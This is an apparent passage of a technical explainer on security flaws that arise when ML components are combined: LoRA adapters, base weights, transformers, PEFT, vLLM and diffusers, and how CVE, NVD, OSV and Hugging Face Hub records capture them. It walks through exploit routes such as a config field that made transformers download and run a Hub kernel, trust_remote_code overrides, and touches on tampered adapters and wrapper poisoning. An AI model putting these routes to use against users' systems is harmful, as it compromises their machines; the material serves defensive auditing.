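# Security vulnerabilities that arise from combining machine-learning components and adapters, and how CVE and Hugging Face records show them

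## How a deployed model is assembled and where its flaws are recorded

A deployed machine-learning model combines parts made by different people. A company or research group trains the base weights, the large files of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Someone else may have trained an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the base weights. Open-source projects write the libraries that load these files and the server that passes users' questions to the model. Each part is a component, and the exact set of components and versions that run together is a stack.

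A composition vulnerability is a flaw that exists only when two components are combined, so a reviewer can approve every component in a stack and still miss it. Traces of such flaws are spread across several public databases. The best known is the CVE list, which gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability a number. Other traces are warnings on the Hub, the public site where Hugging Face hosts models, adapters and datasets. The Hub has more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026).

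### From download to first answer

Suppose a small firm wants a chat assistant for its customers. Its engineer chooses a base model on the Hub and calls a single function in transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. That call downloads the model's configuration, weights and tokenizer, builds the matching network and returns a ready-to-use model, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

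The weights come from whoever trained the model, which may be Meta, Google or an anonymous account. The tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the network takes as input, normally comes from the same source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the tokenizer also matters for security, because changing it can alter how dangerous strings are split. The configuration file is a short text file that lists the model's type and dimensions, and the transformers library uses it to choose which code builds the network. Some repositories also include Python code for designs that the library lacks. A setting called trust_remote_code, off by default, controls whether that code may run.

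Next the engineer adds an adapter from a different account, so that the model answers in the manner of a help desk. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, needs two files for this. One holds the adapter's weights. The other, adapter_config.json, holds the adapter's type, the layers it attaches to and, usually, the name of its base model. An adapter does nothing by itself: Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* tells users that they must have the original model as well. The weights file comes by default in safetensors, a format that Hugging Face recommends as secure, but PEFT also accepts an older format built on pickle, Python's object file format, which can run code when a program opens the file. (A firm that generated images would use diffusers, a sister library, in much the same way.)

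The model runs on PyTorch, the numerical library that reads weight files and does the matrix arithmetic. A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs on top of PyTorch. It is an open-source program that keeps the model in a graphics processor's memory, groups incoming requests and returns the answers. When a customer types a question, the engine inserts the question into the model's prompt template, and the tokenizer turns the result into numbers. From these, the base weights and adapter together produce new numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

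By then the firm depends on eight components from five makers: weights, tokenizer, configuration file, adapter, transformers, PEFT, PyTorch and the serving engine. The libraries also rely on many smaller packages not counted here.

### What an adapter does to the weights

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, began with a hypothesis: the change that fine-tuning makes to a large weight matrix is simple enough for the product of two thin matrices to express it. For one matrix in the network the update is

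W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the base model's matrix, which has d rows and k columns and stays fixed during training. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the adapter's effect, and W′ is the matrix the running model uses. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have about 98,000 together. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions take up 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Training also needs less memory, and an operator can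 switch tasks by swapping adapters while the base model stays loaded.

People share adapters freely because of these savings. An adapter for Llama-2-7B, a 14-gigabyte model, takes up about 10 megabytes, according to *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A hobbyist can train and post one, a stranger can try it within minutes, and users can run several at once to combine the adapters' capabilities. Liu and colleagues also warn that nobody can tell directly from an adapter's weights whether someone has tampered with them.

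Inspecting the file is not enough, because W′ appears in none of the files that the firm downloaded. W comes from the base model's trainer, B and A come from the adapter's weights file, and PEFT reads α and r from the text file beside it. Raising α from 8 to 80 in that text file multiplies the adapter's contribution to W′ by ten, and a checksum of the weights file will still match. The same adapter on a slightly different base model gives a different W′. Using two adapters together adds two products to W, and the result may be a matrix that nobody has trained or tested.

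Merging combines the weights of several models or adapters into one model without further training. In the simplest case, the engineer computes W′ once and saves it as ordinary weights, which makes the model slightly faster to run. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract their product to recover the original weights, but a person who downloads only the merged file cannot, and will see a plain model with no sign of an adapter.

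### What counts as a composition vulnerability

A flaw is a composition vulnerability if exploiting it requires at least two separately made components and a review of any one of them alone would probably miss it.

1. Does exploitation need two separately made parts?
2. Would a review of either part alone have shown the flaw?

A composition vulnerability needs at least two parts and can't be found by examining one part alone. Needing two parts would be too loose a criterion, because every malicious file needs a program to open it. Some serious flaws meet that criterion but aren't composition vulnerabilities. For example, a pickle file with a hidden command does nothing until a library loads it, but a reviewer who takes the file apart can find the command without knowing which library that will be. Similarly, if a file parser writes past the end of its memory when it reads a malformed header,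 an attacker needs a crafted file to exploit it, but the mistake is visible in the parser's own code.

The question about review requires judgement because the review may never have happened. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, pairs it with altered wrapper code and metadata, and uploads the bundle again. The weights are unchanged, so any check of them succeeds, and the model's behaviour changes only when the hidden logic in the wrapper is activated. Whether this case passes the test depends on how closely a reviewer would have read the wrapper. According to the paper, people reuse such wrappers widely and seldom audit them.

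CVE-2026-4372 shows the pattern in transformers, a widely used library. A field in a model's configuration file could point to a second Hub repository, and transformers would download and run that repository's code if an optional package was present. The flaw came from three design choices that, according to Pluto Security, each seemed harmless on its own.

Many real cases are borderline because one patch in one library closes them. The location of the patch does not by itself show that the flaw was in that library all along. Maintainers put a fix where it is easiest to make or where they have the authority to make it, and a check added to a library may guard against something that only an outside file makes dangerous. But if a reviewer could have followed the path from input to harm using only the library's source code, the flaw fails the test, however many parts the attacker used. Each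 case below is therefore judged separately.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) base the numbering of vulnerabilities on where the repair has to happen. Conditions that depend on each other and jointly cause a vulnerability should count as one vulnerability, while problems that can be fixed independently get separate numbers. When one product is vulnerable because of how it uses another, the numbering depends on whether the other product can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; if it cannot, they all share one. The rules do not consider how many makers were involved or whether any of them could have seen the problem, so a reader cannot infer from a record naming one product that this product alone was enough to cause the vulnerability.

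Security classification does have two related terms, "chain" and "composite", which MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the standard list of weakness types, defines in *Chains and Composites*. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for another, as when a miscalculated size leads to a memory buffer that is too small. A composite is a set of weaknesses that create a vulnerability only when all are present, so removing any one prevents the attack. A composition vulnerability often takes one of these forms, but MITRE's terms apply regardless of who wrote the code, and a single team may have written every link of a chain in a single program. MITRE also notes that two code scanners may correctly report different links of the same chain, and their reports will look like unrelated findings. The same difficulty applies to composition vulnerabilities.

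### The databases and what each one holds

CVE-2026-5241 records a flaw in version 5.2.0 of the transformers library that let a downloaded configuration file override a user's refusal to run code that came with a model.

The number and description come from the CVE Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, each vulnerability has one CVE record. The record must identify at least one affected product. Machine-learning software is eligible on the same terms as any other software, because the rules forbid deciding eligibility solely by the type of technology.

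The CVE programme authorises CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign numbers within a stated scope, and these CNAs write most of the records. Many CNAs supply the software in question; others are research groups, national response teams or companies that pay for bug reports. The CNA for CVE-2026-5241 was huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, as OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) shows.

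The same entry has a weakness type and a score. The type, CWE-829, comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's list of kinds of mistake, and covers programs that take in functionality from a source they should not trust. The score is 7.7 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and counts 7.0 to 8.9 as high. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The figure usually published is a base score, which rates the flaw's innate characteristics and does not show whether a firm's own stack contains the other component that an attack requires.

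The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the American standards agency NIST, lists every CVE record and adds scores and product names to some of them. Until this year NIST tried to add these details to every record. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would prioritize records that meet certain criteria and label the rest as not scheduled for immediate work. It also stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA had supplied one. A recent record about a machine-learning library may therefore have no product list in the NVD, and an empty field there is little indication of how serious the flaw is.

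Maintainers often describe flaws in their own software in a GitHub Security Advisory, which has an identifier beginning with GHSA. GitHub's advisory database contains both reviewed and unreviewed advisories. Staff check the reviewed ones and link them to packages in supported registries, including PyPI, the main registry for Python. GitHub imports the unreviewed ones automatically from the NVD without checking whether they are valid or complete.

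OSV gathers vulnerability records from GitHub and many other databases into one format. According to OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is meant to match vulnerabilities to the version numbers that open-source packages actually use, which is hard to automate with older product-naming schemes. OSV also computes aliases, so a reader with a GHSA number can find the CVE number for the same flaw.

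### Three kinds of Hugging Face record

The phrase "Hugging Face security advisories" covers three different things.

| Record | What it concerns | Who issues it | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | A flaw in one of the company's libraries, at stated versions | A CNA, which may be an outside body such as huntr | "CVE", a year and a number |
| GitHub advisory | A flaw in code that the company publishes on GitHub | Usually the library's maintainers | "GHSA" and three groups of four characters |
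| Hub flag | A file or model that someone uploaded to the Hub | A scanner from Hugging Face or an outside firm | A warning on the Hub, with no CVE number |

CVE records and GitHub advisories often describe the same flaw, and they usually recommend upgrading. A Hub flag, by contrast, is the output of a program that examined a file, and it may be wrong. *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face's page on the scanner from the security firm JFrog, states that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

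The absence of one kind of record is therefore weak evidence about the others. A malicious adapter will seldom have a CVE number, because the CVE Program's rules exclude general-purpose malicious code and allow but do not require a number for a product that someone has modified to do harm. It will not normally have a reviewed GitHub advisory either, because the Hub is not one of the registries that GitHub supports. A flag on the Hub may be the only public warning. A faulty library may have a CVE record and an advisory, while scanners flag none of the model files that could trigger the fault. All three kinds of record are poorly suited to a flaw that requires both a certain adapter and a certain library version, and someone who searches for either component alone may find nothing about the combination.

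## Listing the components and fixing their versions

Every search of these databases starts from a name and a version, so a reviewer must first list the components in the stack and their versions. A package manager can supply only part of that list, because the running model also depends on files from the Hub, other repositories that those files point to, and the server's startup options.

### What to record

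Packages are the easiest components to record. On each machine, the engineer exports the installed versions of all packages, including dependencies. For Python, pip freeze does this. A project's requirements file is a poor substitute because it often gives a range such as "4.56 or later", so the version installed depends on when the installer runs. Since pip freeze doesn't list operating-system libraries, the list should also include the container image's hash if the model runs in a container.

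The inventory needs a separate entry for optional extras, which are named groups of additional packages that a user can request along with a library. An extra's name can change between releases. The extra that installs the kernels package is named "hub-kernels" in Hugging Face's setup file for a development version of transformers 4.54. By version 5.1.0 it was named "kernels", as IBM's *transformers-5.1.0 metadata and description* shows. An engineer who requests an extra under the wrong name gets a warning from the installer and no extra package. The inventory should therefore state whether the kernels package itself is installed, and at which version. This matters for CVE-2026-4372 because Pluto Security lists transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable when kernels is also installed.

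A commit serves as the version number for a model or adapter. The Hub keeps each repository's history and gives every saved state a permanent identifier, whereas "main" refers to the newest state. The engineer records the full commit identifier for the base model and each adapter, along with a hash of every file, including adapter_config.json, which contains the scaling constant α. That file usually gives the base model's name without a commit, so the inventory should add the commit the engineer tested.

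Configuration files can refer to other repositories. For example, the auto_map field can direct the loader to Python code in another repository on the Hub. The engineer has to read each configuration file, list every repository it refers to, and do the same for those repositories until no new ones turn up.

A component list can miss repositories that are named only in program code. For example, the documentation for *kernels 0.18.3* on PyPI includes a short program that downloads optimised routines from a Hub repository while it runs, and no package list would show that repository. Starting the model once with an empty download cache and logging every request will reveal such repositories, provided the test run reaches the code that requests them.

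The inventory should also include the options the process is running with, because a single option can change what an attacker can do to a server even when the files and packages are the same. These options are trust_remote_code, the chosen commits, the environment variables and whether the server accepts adapters. Reading them from the live process is safer than relying on a start-up script, which someone may have edited since the process started.

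### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program. An AI bill of materials extends it to models, data and settings. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents one built by adding six fields to CycloneDX, an existing format for software lists. Three fields are hashes of the model file, the container and the job's output. The other three describe the training data, the runtime settings (such as batch size and numerical precision) and the method for keeping private data out of the results.

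That last field is included because the design is meant for research on sensitive data such as health records. None of the six fields is specifically for an adapter or the base-model commit it was tested with, so anyone listing a language-model stack would need to add these. The trust_remote_code setting would have to go under the general runtime settings.

Before a job starts, the team's software queries pip, conda and the system's package manager. During the job, it intercepts imports and model loading to catch components that nobody declared. It looks up each component in the NVD and OSV, and signs the finished list so that later changes are detectable.

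Radanliev and colleagues ran this on 17 data-analysis workflows containing 6,520 components, and the software matched 181 distinct vulnerabilities to them. They benchmarked the matching against two existing scanners, OWASP Dependency-Track and Google's OSV-Scanner. About one in 26 reported matches was wrong (96.2% precision), and the software missed roughly one in twelve of the vulnerabilities it should have found (91.4% recall). The paper doesn't explain how the team decided which matches were correct, and the figures may partly measure agreement with the other two scanners.

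Most of the misses had one of two causes. Some components were absent from the package lists because programs loaded them only at run time. Others, in older containers based on Debian Linux, had ambiguous version numbers. A Linux distributor may fix a flaw without adopting the version number that the vulnerability record lists as fixed, so the number alone does not show whether the flaw is present. Containers are also harder to list completely because their lower layers contain software that the application's own list omits.

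The paper recommends identifying components by hash and marking any that cannot be resolved as unverifiable instead of dropping them. Marking unresolved components is easy to adopt. Hashes are less helpful than they could be because vulnerability records mostly use names and versions, so someone still has to match each hash to a version.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a stack with adapters. The test workflow the paper describes in most detail is a cancer-prediction model built with XGBoost, a library for decision trees. Such a test also cannot count a flaw as missed if it has no public record, so the 91.4% does not show how many composition vulnerabilities the method would miss.

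### Known flaws in language-model code

Published language-model projects seldom come with a good inventory of their components. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models on GitHub. Only 30 had a file listing their dependencies, with an average of 11.9 entries. The code used about 39 packages per repository, although some belong to Python's standard library and need no entry.

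Across all 52 projects, the researchers found 482 different packages, 60.1% of which appeared in only one project. Using Snyk, a commercial vulnerability database, they found 890 vulnerabilities in these packages. Of the models with a dependency file, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable package version. Among packages with any reported vulnerability, a median of 87.5% of versions were affected, so a project that picks a version of one of these packages without checking will usually pick a vulnerable one.

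Only 17.3% of the projects had accepted a code change related to a vulnerability, and 79% of those changes updated a dependency. When maintainers updated a package, they did so within 11 days of the release of a version without the vulnerability in half of the cases.

Old inventories are worth keeping because vulnerabilities can stay undisclosed for years. In the study, half went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. A stack that matches no record today may therefore contain a flaw that becomes public years later. By then the firm will have upgraded several times, and it will need a dated list to tell whether it was ever exposed.

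The researchers arrived at the 75.8% by counting versions in files. They did not test whether each project used the vulnerable code, so the figure does not estimate how many deployed models an attacker could break into. They also left out most models on the Hub, because few come with source code. In addition, a firm that downloads weights and runs them in vLLM has a different set of packages from the project that trained them.

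### When a pinned model still changes

An inventory is useful only while the machine keeps running the components it lists. Engineers therefore pin versions by telling the software to use one exact release or commit. In vLLM, the option --revision pins a model's files and --code-revision pins Python code that comes with them. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM did not apply these pins to everything it loaded, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-47155. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* reproduces the advisory.

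The clearest case is Kimi-Audio, an audio model. Its repository contains the main weights and a subfolder, whisper-large-v3, with the part that processes audio. If an operator reviews one commit and passes it to --revision, vLLM loads the main weights from that commit. But it requests the subfolder's configuration and weights without specifying the commit, so the Hub supplies the current version. If the repository's owner has changed the subfolder since the review, the server combines reviewed main weights with unreviewed audio weights, while the operator's records still show the reviewed commit.

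Corgea lists several similar omissions. vLLM did not apply the pinned revision to the Kimi-K2.5 model's image processor, to some additional weights of the search model BGE-M3, or to weights in the single-file format GGUF when the operator specified the file directly. It also ignored --code-revision when an auto_map field led to Python code in another repository. That case is potentially the worst because the unpinned item is a program. But the advisory does not claim that the flaw bypasses trust_remote_code, so the operator must already have allowed such code to run.

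A routine test would probably not have revealed this. Operators tend to pin the newest commit, and the pinned files are the same as the current ones until somebody changes the repository. To expose the fault, a tester would have to pin an older commit and check whether any newer file arrived.

The official record, MITRE's *Artifact Pin Decay in vLLM allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* (2026), gives the flaw a medium CVSS score of 6.5 and rates an attack as complex. An attacker would need to change a repository that the victim already uses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted no exploitation by 23 June 2026, the day after the record was published. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) is dated 10 June, so for twelve days a search of the CVE list alone could have missed a flaw that was already public.

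CVE-2026-47155 is indirectly relevant to composition because it lets a server run a combination of files that nobody has inventoried. It is not itself a composition vulnerability, since a reviewer could see in vLLM's source code that these calls didn't specify a commit. One precaution is to download the reviewed commit to a local folder, start vLLM from that folder and block its access to the Hub, so that a missing file causes an error instead of a download.

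### One stack on two machines

The firm with the help-desk assistant can now list its own stack. Its engineer tests and merges adapters on a training machine with transformers 4.57.6, the kernels package, PEFT 0.19.1 and torch 2.5.1 (the PyTorch package). A separate serving machine runs vLLM 0.13.0. Both machines load the same base model, a text model in safetensors format that needs no custom code, and the same two adapters, which come from unrelated accounts. The help-desk adapter is also in safetensors format, but the other, which improves answers in German, is in the older pickle-based format.

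The training machine's versions appear to be compatible. Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) lists 16 January 2026 as the release date of transformers 4.57.6. For 4.57.5, one patch earlier, Hugging Face gives Python 3.9 and PyTorch 2.1 as the minimum versions, and torch 2.5.1 meets the PyTorch minimum. The engineer should probably request the extra as "hub-kernels", the name in the earlier 4.x setup file. The compatibility of PEFT 0.19.1 is unconfirmed. Installing everything in an empty environment and running pip check would show whether any requirements are unmet.

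A package that several others share is the most likely source of trouble. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, lists transformers 4.57.3 as needing huggingface_hub, the download library, at version 0.34.0 or later but below 1.0. Red Hat's *TerraKit and vLLM transformers dependency conflict* describes a conflict caused by this upper limit. The copy of transformers that vLLM used needed huggingface_hub below 1.0, while a package called TerraKit needed at least 1.1.4, so no single environment could satisfy both.

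On the serving machine, vLLM determines the torch version. vLLM 0.13.0 was released on 19 December 2025 (vLLM, 2026). Red Hat had requested torch 2.9.0 for vLLM 0.11.1, released a month earlier, and vLLM moved to torch 2.10 only in February 2026, through a change by the contributor atalman (2025). Release 0.13.0 therefore falls in the torch 2.9 period. A question on vLLM's forum, *Hard dependency on Torch 2.9.0?*, gives the exact requirement from that period as 2.9.0. The engineer can confirm the last digit from the installed package.

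Overriding vLLM's PyTorch version requirement would be risky. In the forum thread *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a user with torch 2.9.1 could not install vLLM and asked about forcing the installation. The reply advised against it because vLLM's compiled GPU code depends on a specific PyTorch version.

| Item | Training machine | Serving machine |
|---|---|---|
| Main software | PEFT 0.19.1 | vLLM 0.13.0 |
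| transformers | 4.57.6 | 4.57.3, as a dependency of vLLM |
| kernels package | Present | Absent |
| torch | 2.5.1 | 2.9.0 |
| Base model | Safetensors, pinned commit | Same commit |
| Help-desk adapter | Safetensors, pinned commit | Same commit |
| German adapter | Pickle-based, pinned commit | Same commit |
| trust_remote_code | Off | Off |

The two machines need separate environments, and each will load the same adapter file with a different version of PyTorch, so a check on one machine does not apply to the other.

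vLLM 0.13.0 falls within the affected range for CVE-2026-47155. A tool could easily get this wrong: OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) covers everything before 0.22.0, but its separate list of affected versions includes the release candidate v0.13.0rc1 and omits v0.13.0 itself. The flaw probably does not reach the firm's base model, since none of the cases in the advisory involves an ordinary text model in safetensors. That would change if the firm switched to a GGUF copy of the model.

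Upgrading to 0.22.0 would remove the flaw but change much of the table. The release notes for vLLM 0.21.0 formally deprecate support for transformers version 4, and that release already required torch 2.11.0. The firm would have a new stack, so the engineer would have to repeat the inventory and every check that depends on it.

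## Tracing what a configuration file can make a library run

Both machines in the example stack run with trust_remote_code off, but a model's configuration file may still be able to start a program on them. Since December 2025, at least eight CVE records have described ways for a downloaded repository to run its own code in transformers, vLLM or diffusers with the setting off. In most of these cases, a value in the configuration file points the library to the attacker's code.

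### What trust_remote_code is meant to guarantee

When trust_remote_code is off, a library should not run any code in a model's repository. Diffusers, for example, stops loading and shows an error message with the name of the code file, a link to inspect it and instructions for allowing it to run. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the message.

Many firms rely on this refusal. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, companies write policies around the setting, and automated scanners search source code for places that turn it on. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes untrusted code that runs during model loading as a critical concern for the sharing sites ModelScope and OpenCSG as well.

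Even when the setting works, it covers only code that comes with a model. It does not make a pickle file safe to open or limit code the user has approved.

The trust_remote_code setting is an ordinary argument that functions pass to one another, so programmers have to write a check at every place where the library could load downloaded code. A place without a check runs the code whatever the user chose. To find out whether the setting protects a stack, a reviewer has to find all the places where the library could load such code.

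### How CVE-2026-4372 worked

Exploiting CVE-2026-4372 requires two repositories on the Hub. One holds a model with ordinary weights and a configuration file with one extra field, and the other holds a Python package. The victim loads the model by name and never refers to the package, and a scan of the model's repository finds no code. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traced the route from one repository to the other.

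Transformers first downloads config.json and turns it into a Python object. It handles a few known fields individually, such as the model type and vocabulary size. A loop then copies every remaining field onto the object under the name it has in the file. Before the fix, the loop had no list of allowed or forbidden names.

One attribute of that object, _attn_implementation_internal, specifies which attention code to use. Attention is the part of the network that relates each piece of the input to the others, and the transformers library can compute it with several routines that differ mainly in speed. The library normally sets this attribute itself. The leading underscore marks the attribute as private, but Python does not enforce this, so the loop could overwrite it like any other.

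When transformers builds the network, it reads the value through a similarly named property, `_attn_implementation`. If the value has the form `owner/repository`, transformers treats it as the address of a kernel, a package of optimised routines on the Hub. It checks only the form, so any repository's address passes.

Finally, transformers passes the address to the separate kernels package, which downloads the repository and imports it. Importing a Python package runs the code in its `__init__.py` file. The attacker's code therefore runs with the victim's permissions before the loading call returns, and the model can then work normally. No step in this process checked `trust_remote_code`.

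The clean-up code in transformers removed `_attn_implementation_internal` when saving a configuration. When reading one, it replaced the public field, `attn_implementation`, with the value the caller had passed, but it did not remove the internal field. An attacker's value would arrive during reading.

Pluto Security lists transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable when the kernels package is installed. The library has supported kernels since version 4.50.0, but a reorganisation of the code in 4.56.0 created the exploitable route. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* instead lists every version before 5.3.0 and omits the kernels package, so readers cannot tell from its description that two machines with the same version of transformers can differ in exposure. Pluto's range is more credible because Pluto identifies the change that created the route. NVD's wider range would lead some firms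 to upgrade older versions unnecessarily.

An engineer may have the kernels package installed without having chosen it, because the "all" extra of transformers and Hugging Face's reference container files both include it.

### Why each choice looked acceptable

The copying loop presumably saved a lot of work, because it accepted any field and programmers didn't have to list each new model family's settings. It had been in the library since the early days. As long as the attention field could only select a built-in routine, a hostile value would probably have caused nothing worse than an error or a slow model. Kernel loading made the same field much more dangerous without any change to the loop.

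The clean-up code handled the field users set and the files the library wrote. A programmer who assumed that private attributes never come from outside would have seen no gap in the code.

The kernel loader is reasonable if the user supplies the repository name. Hugging Face's *Loading kernels* shows users passing this name to get faster attention, and someone who types it has chosen to run that repository's code. In the attack, the name came from a downloaded file, and the loader received it as plain text with no way to determine its source.

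CVE-2026-4372 narrowly passes the test for a composition vulnerability. It clearly meets the first part, since exploitation needs the attacker's file, transformers and the kernels package. It less clearly meets the second, that a review of any one part would not have exposed the flaw. Pluto doubts that even a careful manual review of the plain-text configuration file would flag the extra field, and the kernels package did what its makers intended. However, most of the route lies in the transformers source code, and a reviewer who followed it to the final call and knew what kernels does with an address would have found the flaw. That reviewer would have had to trace a value through a general-purpose loop and a change of name, and the harmful import happens in a different package.

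### What the fix changed

Version 5.3.0 of transformers changed the copying loop to skip _attn_implementation_internal and a similar field, _experts_implementation_internal. It also changed the kernel loader to refuse any repository outside kernels-community, an organisation on the Hub that Hugging Face trusts, unless the user explicitly allows it. Either change would have stopped the attack that Pluto described. The loader check should also stop an attacker who finds another way to supply the address.

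The sources disagree about how a user gives that permission. According to Pluto Security, the user sets trust_remote_code=True, but Hugging Face's guide for transformers 5.9.0 gives a separate argument, allow_all_kernels=True. Whatever the reason, a company whose policy forbids only trust_remote_code should also forbid allow_all_kernels, and its scanners should search for both.

The kernels package now has its own check, which Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026) announced in July. By default, the package loads kernels only from trusted publishers, and kernels from other publishers need trust_remote_code=True. This protects programs that call the package directly. The package does not yet verify signatures when it loads a kernel, so someone who stole a trusted publisher's Hub account could still distribute a malicious kernel. The announcement does not discuss versions of transformers from before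 the fix, so upgrading kernels alone is a poor substitute for upgrading transformers.

### Forbidden fields or permitted fields

The loop's two exceptions form a list of forbidden fields, which is easy to add and lets existing configuration files still load. However, somebody has to recognise every dangerous field in advance. A routine reorganisation made the attention field dangerous, and whoever makes the next such change would have to remember to update the list. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, so that a downloaded file could set only those the developers had approved.

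Allowing only listed entries can stop a library from loading ordinary configuration files. Some configuration classes in transformers now use strict validation, which checks that each declared field has the right type. The class for EuroBERT, a text model, failed to reload saved files that contained extra entries such as "architectures". SemanticDiff's *Fix* shows the repair, which let the class accept extra entries, as its parent class already did. SemanticDiff's *fix* shows a change that corrected wrong declarations in more than a dozen model classes, where programmers had declared true-or-false settings as whole numbers, a mistake that would have made strict validation fail.

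Strict validation of this kind would not have stopped CVE-2026-4372, because a repository's address is valid text and would pass a type check. Hugging Face's documentation also describes an option to accept arbitrary extra arguments. When enabled, this option still lets undeclared fields through.

Even a true list of permitted fields would miss some attacks, because an attacker can put a malicious value in a field that the developers want to allow. The dangerous field in CVE-2026-5241 was a declared part of the model's configuration class, and two of the vLLM flaws used `auto_map`, which has a legitimate purpose. Both fields would probably have been on any such list.

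A check at the point where code loads is therefore more valuable than either kind of list, but a permitted list is worth adding as a second layer. A firm can apply its own without waiting for the library to adopt one. Pluto recommends scanning configuration files before loading them and rejecting any with unexpected fields that begin with an underscore. That rule would have caught the attention field, though someone has to decide which fields of this kind are expected.

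### A downloaded file overrides the user's choice

LightGlue is a network that matches points between two images. It needs another network to find the points, so loading LightGlue also loads that network. According to NVD's record of CVE-2026-5241, the LightGlue configuration class read trust_remote_code from config.json and passed it to the load of the point-finding network. If an attacker's file set the value to True, the attacker's Python code would run even if the user had set it to False when loading LightGlue.

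A firm that never works with images may still be exposed. The library's Auto classes determine the model class from the downloaded repository. In Hugging Face's example, calling AutoModel with a BERT repository produces a BertModel. An attacker's file could probably select LightGlue in the same way, even if the victim expected a chat model.

The security company SentinelOne reports that the patch removed the trust_remote_code field from the LightGlue configuration class and stopped passing it to the inner load. GitLab lists 5.5.0 as the first fixed version and every earlier version as affected, although the official description names only 5.2.0. A firm that upgraded to 5.3.0 to fix CVE-2026-4372 would therefore still have this flaw.

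CVE-2026-5241 does not meet the test for a composition vulnerability, because a reviewer could see from the transformers source alone that the code took the value from the configuration file and passed it to the inner load.

### Another library skips the check

vLLM reads many of the same configuration files as transformers, partly with its own code and partly by calling functions from transformers. One such function, get_class_from_dynamic_module, follows an auto_map entry to a Python file, downloads the file and runs it. In transformers the Auto classes check trust_remote_code before they fetch any code, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a note from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. A program that calls the function directly skips that check unless its programmers add one.

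vLLM did this in its configuration class for a Nemotron model that handles both images and text. The class took the auto_map entry for the image part, fetched the Python class it pointed to and used it immediately. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* describes how an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository with an auto_map entry that pointed to a malicious one. Version 0.11.1 of vLLM fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-66448.

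The same omission remained in a more general part of vLLM, the registry that matches each model to the code that can run it. During server startup, the registry passed auto_map entries to the transformers function without checking the user's setting. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, affects versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.0, and version 0.14.0 fixed it. According to OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026), an attacker must be able to influence the model's repository or local folder but does not need access to the server's interface, because the code runs before the server takes any requests.

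Both flaws pass the test. A reviewer of transformers alone would have seen the Auto classes make the check before fetching code, and a reviewer of vLLM alone would have seen a call to a function from a widely used library. The danger arose because each library's code relied on the other's to make the check, and a reviewer would have had to read both to notice. The function's name hints at what it does, so a suspicious reviewer of vLLM might have looked it up, but one who read only vLLM's own code would probably not have noticed that the check was missing. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* describes the flaw as one in vLLM, which is where the repair belonged.

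Two model files in vLLM still overrode the user's setting after both patches, because they hardcoded trust_remote_code=True when loading parts of the Nemotron and Kimi-K2.5 models. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) records this as CVE-2026-27893, which version 0.18.0 fixed. Rapid7 lists the same two files under CVE-2026-4944 and calls the flaw an incomplete fix of the earlier two. Exploiting it requires the same kind of malicious repository, but the flaw fails the test because a text search of vLLM's source would have found the hardcoded value.

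### The check and the load use different information

The diffusers library loads image, video and audio generators as pipelines, which coordinate several models. Loading has two phases. In the first, the `download` function fetches the repository's files and checks whether they include custom code that needs the user's permission. In the second, the library reads the local copy, works out which pipeline class to use and imports it. Before version 0.38.0, only the first phase included this check, and Zaban and Shani trace several flaws to the separation between checking and importing.

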